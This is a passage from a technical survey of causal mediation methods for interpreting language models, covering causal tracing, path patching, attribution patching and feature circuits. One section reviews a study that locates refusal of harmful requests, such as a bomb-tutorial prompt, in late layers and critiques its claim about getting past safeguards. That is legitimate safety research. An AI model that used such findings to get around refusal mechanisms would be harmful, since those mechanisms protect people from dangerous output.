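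The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet edits in that range still worked.

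These figures have a weakness: ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for any measure to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for the traces to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points. The traces were most useful when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is the task most like causal tracing.

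### What a trace says about storage

All three runs of causal tracing use the same weights and differ only in their activations, whereas editing a model changes its weights. In Pearl's equations, tracing sets the mediator M to another value, while editing replaces the function f that computes M. A large indirect effect at one location in the network shows that information about the subject passes through it on the way to the output. It doesn't show that the weights there supplied the fact, or that changing them is the best way to change the answer.

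Hase and colleagues draw a similar distinction and don't reject causal tracing. They think it shows where representations carry factual information, and they credit it with revealing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME also works best on average. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, so editing one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new fact, but not where the old one was stored.

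Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthen this objection by studying a different behaviour, truthful question answering. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often did nothing. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that could each match the effect of adjusting the attention layers throughout the model. None of the five had scored highly on the probes. The study selected heads with probes rather than causal tracing, but its result undermines any argument that infers a unique location from a successful edit.

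Knowing a model's mechanism can still help with editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Edits to components chosen by causal tracing and similar methods often worked no better than updating the whole model. The researchers got more durable results by editing only the feed-forward layers that seemed to look up the fact. For facts about athletes, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at naming the athlete's sport rose quickly. For other facts, they chose the layers that most affected the answer through the components that later extract it.

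After these edits, the old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions. They also returned more slowly, or not at all, when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Guo and colleagues suspect that methods based only on the output tend to select components that extract an answer, so editing those components leaves the underlying information intact. An edit can then score well on the original prompt and still fail when someone asks the question another way.

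### Other architectures and changing facts

The location of the effect also differs between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), using 100 facts that the model had completed correctly. At the last subject token, early feed-forward layers had the largest effects in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers had the largest effects in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

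However, when Choe and colleagues restored a hidden state and held those attention layers at their noisy values, the effect barely fell. They conclude that this test doesn't suppress attention well enough. The two tests may also measure different things. Restoring an attention output tests whether it can improve the answer in a noisy run, while freezing it tests whether a restored hidden state can improve the answer without it, which may be possible if the information has another route. Zeroing the outputs of five consecutive layers also suggested that attention matters more in these models, though this experiment measured how many of the model's top predictions were related to the subject, rather than an indirect effect.

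*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that, as in earlier work, feed-forward blocks mattered most at the last subject token and attention mattered most at the position of the answer. This held in four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The early peak was weaker in the masked diffusion models, which suggests that they spread recall over more of the network.

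A single stored answer is also not enough for facts that change, such as who leads a country in a given year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, added time expressions to prompts for four models and found two routes by which these expressions influence the answer. In one, the last position attends directly to the time expression, and feed-forward blocks in the upper layers then favour the answer that fits it. The two routes have additive effects, and both contribute to the answer for most questions. Feed-forward blocks at the end of the prompt therefore help select the answer, which a search for one storage site at the subject could miss.

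### Spoken facts, May 2026

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* whether a model recalls a fact in the same way when the prompt is spoken instead of written. They studied SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of text and speech. SpiritLM receives speech as a sequence of sound tokens.

The study converted prompts for the facts used by Meng and colleagues into synthetic speech. It kept the facts that SpiritLM could complete correctly or nearly correctly, and reports results on 754 prompts. The model answered in text whether the prompt was spoken or written. Adding noise to the subject is harder in speech than in text because nothing in the sequence marks where the name begins and ends. The researchers used a speech recognition model to match each written token to a stretch of sound, then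 added noise to the sound tokens for the subject. They grouped the resulting effects by written token to compare speech with text.

With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were almost identical to those of the original text model, so the additional training on speech had apparently left the recall mechanism intact. With spoken prompts, the average indirect effects were far smaller and more spread out, although some effect remained around the subject in both the feed-forward and attention layers. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over only partly from text to speech.

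They acknowledge that the noise or the matching of sounds to words could also explain the difference. One spoken word usually covers several sound tokens, so restoring the state at one of them may repair only part of the name. The model may also have assigned lower probabilities to its answers to spoken prompts. That would reduce both the total and indirect effects, even if the same components were involved in recall. For this reason, the study of masked diffusion models divides each indirect effect by the gap between the clean and noisy runs. Doing the same for speech, and restoring all the sound tokens of a word together, would give a fairer comparison. The results also come from only one model and one synthetic voice system.

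### Harmful output, April 2026

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, returned to using pairs of real prompts, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and the same request with "book" in place of "bomb". They inserted activations from the run on the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one, testing six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

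Their outcome covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens. As in CausaLM, the distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences. The indirect effect of a component M is then

IE(M) = distance(harmful, harmless) − distance(harmful with M replaced, harmless)

If the distance is 1.2 before the replacement and 0.9 after it, the effect is 0.3. A negative effect means the replacement moved the prediction further from the harmless one.

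The middle layers had effects near zero, the late layers had positive effects, and the final layer had a negative effect in every model. Late feed-forward blocks also had positive effects, up to about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while most attention blocks had almost none. Replacing small blocks of neurons made no significant difference. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late feed-forward blocks produce a signal about harmfulness, and that a few neurons in the final layer use this signal to control whether the model allows or refuses the request.

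The layer results don't fit the intervention the paper describes, replacing all hidden states at a layer. If these were the full residual stream at every position, the effect at every layer would be the whole starting distance, which can't be negative. The experiment may have replaced only what each layer adds to the stream, or some prompt pairs may have had different lengths, leaving some positions without a counterpart. A negative effect in the final layer is hard to interpret as evidence of a gate without knowing which of these happened.

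The outcome also doesn't measure harm. A model that has learned to refuse will probably begin its reply to the bomb prompt with a refusal, so a component that moves the prediction towards the book prompt may contribute to the refusal rather than to harmful output. Some of the distance may also reflect the difference in topic. In the bomb example, the most probable next token was "calor" before the intervention and "shelter" after replacing layer 22 or 24. Neither token is an obvious start to a refusal or a tutorial, though Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the change as the model getting past its safeguards.

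The claim about a few decisive neurons is also weak, since insignificant effects for small blocks are what one would expect if many neurons each contributed a little. The study also found that the last quarter of the prompt mattered most in the late layers. The architecture makes this likely for any prompt, because the model predicts the next token from the last position.

Ganguli and Moraffah then used the results to build a defence that pushes activations in the three late layers with the largest effects towards those of harmless prompts. It improved the models' defence by about 4%. This shows that the intervention can help, but only a comparison with other layers could show that the mediation analysis had found the right layers.

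## From single components to paths and circuits, from 2022

Patching a head shows how much of an effect passes through it, but not where the effect goes next. The head may raise a word's score directly, or it may change what a later head does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) separated these two possibilities in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used this to trace how GPT-2 small performs a whole task, working from the output back to the input.

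The task is to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The outcome Y is the right name's score before the softmax minus the other name's. For GPT-2 small, Y averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

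One of these sentences is the reference input x. The changed input x' uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't indicate which name is the answer.

### Path patching in four runs

Suppose we want to know whether a head h affects some later part of the model, the receiver, without acting through other heads. Wang and colleagues called their procedure path patching:

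1. Run the model on x' and store every head's output.
2. Run it on x and store every head's output.
3. Run it on x again, with h's output from the first run and every other head fixed at its output from the second. Recompute the feed-forward blocks, and store what the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on x once more, give the receiver the stored value, and let everything after the receiver respond.

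The outcome of the fourth run minus Y(x) is a path-specific effect. It includes every route from the input to h and from the receiver to the output, but between h and the receiver it includes only routes through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the third run is enough to compute the effect.

Wang and colleagues call this a direct effect because they treat the head as the cause. This differs from the natural direct effect (NDE) of the input, which leaves the mediator at its reference value. Here, only the head's output comes from x'.

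### Working back from the answer

When the final residual stream was the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect at the last word. Patching 9-6, 9-9 or 10-0 sharply lowered the preference for the right name. These heads give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues fed names through the heads' copying matrices, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two others, 10-7 and 11-10, lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

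Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read. They therefore made the name movers' queries the receiver, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence those queries. Patching these four heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

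The four heads themselves attend mostly to the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that change the content they copy from there. They then repeated the search for the heads behind those. This gave the following groups, from early layers to late ones:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2-2, 4-11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
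| Duplicate-token heads | 0-1, 0-10, 3-0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5-5, 5-8, 5-9, 6-9 | The second "John" | Give the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7-3, 7-9, 8-6, 8-10 | The last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9-6, 9-9, 10-0 | The last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
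| Negative name movers | 10-7, 11-10 | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | The last word | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads could transmit which name is repeated or where that name first occurred. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Outputs from a sentence with other names in the same pattern reduced the score difference from 3.55 to 2.45. When the repeated name was the same but the first two names were swapped, the difference fell to −0.99, meaning the model now scored "John" higher. The heads therefore seem to transmit mainly the position where the repeated name first occurred.

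### Knocking out whole groups

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads only after knocking out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The score difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the altered model, other heads had replaced much of the name movers' contribution, and the negative name movers reduced the score difference by less than before.

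Path patching holds all the other heads at their reference outputs, so it measures only what the name movers contribute directly. A knockout lets later heads respond, so the 5% reflects both the loss of the name movers and the later heads' compensation for it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compensation comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Later studies measured this compensation in other settings and called it self-repair.

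A set of components that carries out a task is called a circuit. This circuit has 26 heads and kept 87% of the original score difference when all other heads were knocked out. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model. A circuit can therefore match the model's average behaviour while leaving out heads that have opposing effects or stand in for one another, which makes such a match a weak test.

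A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks whether the two still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups, and the smaller circuit did not. But a deliberate search for bad cases found sets whose removal made the 26-head circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original effect, so the circuit is clearly incomplete. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward blocks unexplained, although knocking out all of those after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

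The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence before the last one, for instance to say that Mary had a good day. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with the known circuit.

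### Testing any set of paths

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. For example, suppose a toy network has two layers. The first doubles its input, the second squares the stream it reads, and each adds its result to the stream. For an input of 1, the stream after the first layer is 1 + 2 = 3, and the output is 3 + 9 = 12. For an input of 2, the output is 6 + 36 = 42, so the total effect of changing the input from 1 to 2 is 30.

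To measure the effect that runs from the first layer through the second:

1. Run the network on 2 and store the first layer's result, 4.
2. Run it on 1 and store the stream after the first layer, 3.
3. Compute the second layer as if the first had produced 4 while the input was still 1. It reads 1 + 4 = 5 and gives 25.
4. Add this to the stream from the second run. The output is 3 + 25 = 28.

The effect along this path is 28 − 12 = 16. Ordinary patching of the first layer would give an output of 5 + 25 = 30 and an effect of 18, because it also includes the 2 units that go directly from the first layer to the output. The path calculation uses two values for the first layer at once, 4 for the second layer and 2 for the output. This makes the first layer a recanting witness, and in a study of people the effect along the path would be impossible to determine.

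For larger networks, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make a copy of each component for every path that uses it, so that each path starts from its own copy of the input. They can then give x' to some paths and x to the rest. The resulting change in the outcome is Pearl's path-specific effect. If the chosen paths are all the paths through one component, this effect is that component's natural indirect effect (NIE).

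They use the method in the opposite direction from Wang and colleagues. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, and the test gives x' to all the others. If the list is right, the outcome should hardly change. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change through the other paths) / (average total effect)

In the toy network, suppose the hypothesis is that only the path through both layers matters. Giving 2 to the other three paths changes the output by 10, to 22, so the hypothesis explains 1 − 10/30 = 67% of the total. The path's own effect is only 16/30, or 53%. The score is higher because it also includes a 4-unit interaction between the path and the others.

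Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to an accepted explanation of induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if a text mentions Nathan and later has a capital "N", these heads make "athan" more likely. In the accepted explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head looks for a match. In a small transformer with two attention layers, these two steps explained 28% of what the two induction heads contributed. Adding paths raised the figure to 73.5%, partly because one of the heads also copies words that tend to be repeated, whether or not they follow a matching word.

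A high score doesn't show that the list of paths is complete. If five identical heads determine the output by majority vote, any three of them fully account for it, and the other two seem irrelevant.

### Estimating the effect from a slope

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. That is manageable for 144 heads but not for the neurons in a large model. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron values to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

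Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced under this name, replaces these runs with an estimate:

NIE ≈ (M(x') − M(x)) · ∂Y/∂M

The last factor is the gradient, the slope of the outcome with respect to the mediator, measured in the run on x. Two ordinary forward passes give M(x) and M(x') for every component. One backward pass, the calculation normally used to adjust a model's weights in training, gives all the slopes. For each pair of prompts, three passes therefore give an estimate for every component, however many components the model has.

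In the toy network, let M be the first layer's result. M changes from 2 to 4, and the slope at M = 2 is 7, so the estimate is 2 · 7 = 14. The true NIE is 18, because the slope rises as M increases.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same approximation for edges, the connections between pairs of components. They scored every edge and removed the weakest ones. On average across their tasks, this method recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods, which had relied on exact patching.

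### Two kinds of missed components

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components.

The first is saturation. Suppose a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one of two positions. Small changes in its query barely affect the weights, so the slope is almost zero. But a query from the other prompt could split the attention evenly. The weight would then change by about 0.5, while the estimate from the slope is 0.007.

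The second is cancellation. A component may raise the outcome by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the approximation puts the indirect part at −9.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total effect is 0.01. That is 99% too low, and the component disappears from the ranking.

Their improved version, AtP*, has a correction for each problem:

- For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the slope only from there on. For all heads together, this costs less than two extra runs.
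- To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the slope that comes through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer responsible for the −9.99 leaves an estimate of 10.

The second correction helps find components but no longer gives a signed estimate of the NIE. Kramár and colleagues use the scores to decide which components to patch exactly. They waste one run if a component's score is too high, but may never check the component if its score is too low. To limit that risk, they also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

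They compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than exact patching in random order or patching components in groups, and AtP* missed fewer of them. They recommend AtP* for single pairs of prompts. Over many pairs, cancellation tends to average out, so the attention correction alone is enough for heads, and neurons may need no correction. They suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, where the changes are larger and less linear.

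### Corrections for curvature, June 2026

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the remaining error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not to the patched component's own non-linearity. When they corrected neurons using only the curve of their own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, far worse than no correction. The attention fix in AtP* can't remove the error from the rest of the network either, because it recomputes only the first step after the patch.

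Their correction adds the next term of the same approximation:

NIE ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the mediator, g is the gradient, and H describes how the gradient changes. In the toy network the slope rises by 2 per unit, so the extra term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, and the estimate becomes exactly 18. Real networks also have higher-order terms. If these are large, one step can overshoot, so a longer version splits the change into several steps and recomputes the slope at each.

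The table gives the average error for the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
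| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for the indirect-object task in two of the three models. It hardly helps on factual recall, where the estimates remain poor. In GPT-2 small, head 4-11, one of the previous-token heads, had the seventh-largest true effect, but the error led attribution patching to rank it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

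Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components that a reliability score flags, and report 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score is half of |δᵀHδ| divided by the size of the first estimate, so computing it already requires the term that the one-step correction adds. The procedure should save computation mainly when the flagged components get the longer correction.

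### Function vectors

The indirect effect can also help researchers find a signal to reuse elsewhere. A language model that sees "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will often continue with "slow" without being told that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry the information about the task.

In "Function Vectors in Large Language Models", Todd et al. shuffled the answers in a reference prompt so that its examples no longer showed any task. For each attention head, they replaced the output at the last token with the head's average output over prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this effect over many tasks and took the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest averages. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads'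 average outputs on that task.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples. Across six tasks, including opposites, plurals and translation into French, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave only 9.5%, which supports the choice of heads. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

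The score that selects the heads is close to an NIE, but the inserted value is an average over many prompts rather than the value from one changed input. The later test is no longer mediation analysis, because it adds a vector without replacing anything. It shows that the vector is enough to trigger a task, but not that it is necessary when the prompt contains examples. Function vectors are still in use. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) builds one for understanding negated sentences and tests it on sentences that were not in the examples.

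### Sparse feature circuits

Heads and neurons often take part in many unrelated tasks, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, which they call features, as mediators. They wrote each activation in Pythia-70M as

activation = sum of (feature strength · feature direction) + constant + error

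where only a few strengths are above zero and the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A sparse feature circuit is the set of features and errors with large estimated indirect effects, together with the strongest connections between them.

Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with attribution patching or, for better accuracy in the early layers, with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between M(x) and M(x'). In the toy network, the average slope between 2 and 4 is 9, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 18.

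On four of the agreement structures from Finlayson and colleagues, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error term can contain as much information as a whole activation. Without the error terms in the residual stream, performance collapsed. The circuits also included every component in the first two layers, which respond to particular words and so would not carry over to new sentences.

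People rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons, which lets a person edit a circuit by hand. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. On balanced test data, its answer was correct only 61.9% of the time and matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Without using balanced training data, a person then read through the circuit's features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. This raised accuracy to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%. The researchers had single texts instead of pairs for this experiment, so they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero.

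### Which effect each method estimates

In the table, the model runs on prompt x, and prompt x' supplies the new value. Swapping the two prompts turns an NIE into the negative of a total indirect effect (TIE). Sign conventions also differ, as Mueller and colleagues subtract the patched outcome from the original one, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse.

| Method | Effect it measures or estimates |
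|---|---|
| Activation patching | NIE |
| Causal tracing | NIE, with the noisy prompt as x |
| Path patching from a head to a receiver | Path-specific effect through both, avoiding other heads in between |
| Path patching of a hypothesis | Path-specific effect of all paths that the hypothesis leaves out |
| Group knockout | Effect of setting heads to an average value; generally not an NIE |
| Attribution patching | Linear estimate of the NIE |
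| AtP* | Score for ranking components by the size of their NIE |
| Integrated gradients, second-order correction | Closer estimates of the NIE |
| Edge attribution patching | Linear estimate of the path-specific effect through one connection |
| Head scores for function vectors | Nearly an NIE, with the shuffled prompt as x and an average as the new value |
| Adding a function vector | None of the mediation effects |
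| Sparse feature circuits from pairs of prompts | Estimated NIE of each feature |
| Sparse feature circuits from single texts | Estimated effect of setting each feature to zero |

In 2026 attribution patching remains the standard first step. Zhang and Wang describe its use in automated circuit discovery, sparse feature circuits and tracing features in large models, and the use of exact patching for a short list of candidates. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* also lists edge attribution patching and a version that uses integrated gradients. Newer alternatives include RelP, which changes the rule for passing gradients backwards through the network, and Guided-AP, which learns the typical errors of attribution patching from a few exact measurements.

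The choice of method still depends largely on model size. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimated that computing integrated gradients for every head would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours.

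## Choosing the replacement value, the outcome scale and the prompts, from 2023

Two researchers who patch the same attention head without approximation can still report very different effects, because the result depends on the value they insert, the outcome they compute and the prompts they average over. Papers often leave these choices implicit, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026).

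### The inserted value

Suppose a head's output is a single number M, which is 9 on the nurse prompt, 11 on the man prompt and 10 on average over ordinary text. The outcome is Y = M − 10, so Y is −1 on the nurse prompt. Replacing M on that prompt gives these results:

| Inserted value | New Y | Effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | −9 | What would the model do if this head added nothing? |
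| Average, 10 | 0 | +1 | How much does this prompt's difference from the average matter? |
| Value from the man prompt, 11 | +1 | +2 | What would changing "nurse" to "man" do through this head alone? |

Replacing the head's output with zero has by far the largest effect, and in the opposite direction. This is because the later layers are adapted to a head that always adds about 10, and the effect has little to do with gender.

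A researcher can also insert random noise, which shows how sensitive the outcome is to disturbance at that point. Zero, averages and noise resemble controlled interventions, because the inserted value doesn't depend on a matched prompt. But a controlled direct effect (CDE) compares two prompts, so a single ablation isn't enough to measure one. Only the value from the man prompt gives a natural indirect effect (NIE). Researchers also commonly insert the head's value from a randomly chosen prompt, which resembles the interventional effects that replace a person's own mediator with a random draw.

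Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show how much the choice of replacement value can matter. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the circuit Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to complete a year that must be later than one in the prompt. Inserting averages gave a circuit of 28 connections. Inserting values from matched prompts gave 16, all among the 28. When they also took the median of the prompts' scores instead of the sum, they got 10 connections, only three of which were among the 28. Yet all three circuits matched the full model about equally well, each giving a different answer from it on 19 or 20% of prompts. On subject-verb agreement, switching from averages to matched prompts changed only one connection out of 25.

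### Noising and denoising

If we run the model on prompt u and insert the mediator's value from prompt u', we measure

Y(u, M(u')) − Y(u)

This is the NIE of changing the input from u to u', which equals the negative of the total indirect effect (TIE) of changing it from u' to u.

Researchers usually call the prompt that contains what the model needs to answer correctly the clean prompt, and the other the corrupted prompt. Noising means running the model on the clean prompt and inserting a value from the corrupted one, and denoising does the reverse. With the corrupted prompt as the reference, denoising gives the NIE and noising gives minus the TIE. Méloux and colleagues take the clean prompt as the reference, so for them noising gives the NIE.

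The two directions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two heads carry the same name forward, and Y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Patching one head changes Y as follows:

| | Denoising one head | Noising one head |
|---|---|---|
| **Either head is enough** | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 1 |
| **The model needs both heads** | From 0 to 0 | From 1 to 0 |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows the common description of noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. This description is correct only given the state of the rest of the model in that run. Each head in the first row is sufficient when the other is corrupted, and neither is necessary when the other is intact.

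A paper therefore has to make the direction of patching clear. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) patched activations between "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" to find where models represent metaphor. Their description of the method patches activations from the metaphorical sentence into a run on the literal one, but the caption of the results describes the reverse, so a reader can't tell which effect the figure shows.

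### Noisy prompts and matched prompts

Causal tracing creates its reference input by adding noise, which gives a prompt no writer would produce. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this noise with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They studied only denoising.

The experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of prompts and restored several neighbouring feed-forward layers at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was only a half to a fifth as high with replaced words. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replaced words gave the sharper pattern, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect.

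In the indirect-object task, noise appears to disrupt the model's mechanism as well as remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads behaved normally and switched names. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after the replacement, but only about half of it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words, and using noise only when no similar word has the same number of tokens.

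Researchers must still decide which words to replace. Changing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every variant of the method. Neither result is wrong, because each change traces different information through the model.

Changing the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small also gave Méloux and colleagues different circuits, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. Weak and strong noise test for different effects, since a component may respond only to large changes in the input.

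### Ratios, probabilities and logit differences

The outcome scale can make two neurons that act independently seem to reinforce each other. Suppose changing either neuron triples the odds of "he" over "she". On the scale of the GPT-2 gender study, Y(x, M(x')) / Y(x) − 1, each neuron scores 3 − 1 = 2. Changing both multiplies the odds by 9 and scores 8, twice the sum of the separate scores. On a logarithmic scale, each neuron has an effect of ln 3, or about 1.1, and the joint effect is ln 9, or about 2.2, which equals the sum of the separate effects.

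This may account for some of the synergy that Vig and colleagues found between neurons. If individual effects add up to S and combine only by multiplying, their joint effect on a single prompt can't exceed e^S − 1. For GPT-2 small, S was 4.0, which gives a limit of about 54, but the joint effect was 112. For GPT-2 XL, S was 2.9, which gives a limit of about 17, and the joint effect was 225. These figures are averages, though, and a few prompts with unusually large effects could raise the average joint effect above the limit. Repeating the analysis with logarithms would show how much synergy remains.

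The logit difference is the difference between two tokens' scores before the softmax, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Independent direct contributions add up on this scale, apart from the rescaling step.

Effects that add up in logit differences don't add up in probabilities. If only two answers are possible, logit differences of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98%. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference can therefore raise the probability by about 10 percentage points if the difference starts at −4, or by 38 if it starts at −2.

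Probability also has a floor at zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of 3% on the corrupted prompt, so no head could lower it by more than 3 points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 2.7 points. Head 11-10, a negative name mover, lowered the probability by 2.2 points and so went undetected, though it was detected when they measured effects by logit difference.

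Their results for factual recall also depended on the scale. With replaced words, the last subject token had 4.3 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens on probability, but only 1.2 times their total effect on the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.7 and 0.8. Causal tracing's emphasis on the last subject token therefore results partly from measuring probability.

The logit difference ignores a head that makes all names more likely. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage when the task is to choose between two names, but it would be a drawback for a researcher asking why the model produces a name at all. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used the log probability of the correct word. Their models had to infer a word from a description, such as "moon" from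 "Earth's natural satellite". Log probability doesn't require a specific wrong answer for comparison and has no lower bound, but it also rises when a component merely suppresses other words.

Both papers also report normalised effects:

share restored = (Y_patched − Y_corrupted) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. This scale makes prompts with different total effects comparable, but it can give too much weight to prompts where the total effect is tiny. Suppose a patch restores 1 out of 10 on one prompt and 0.1 out of 0.1 on another. The average share is 55%, while the average effect divided by the average total is 11%.

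### Averages over prompts

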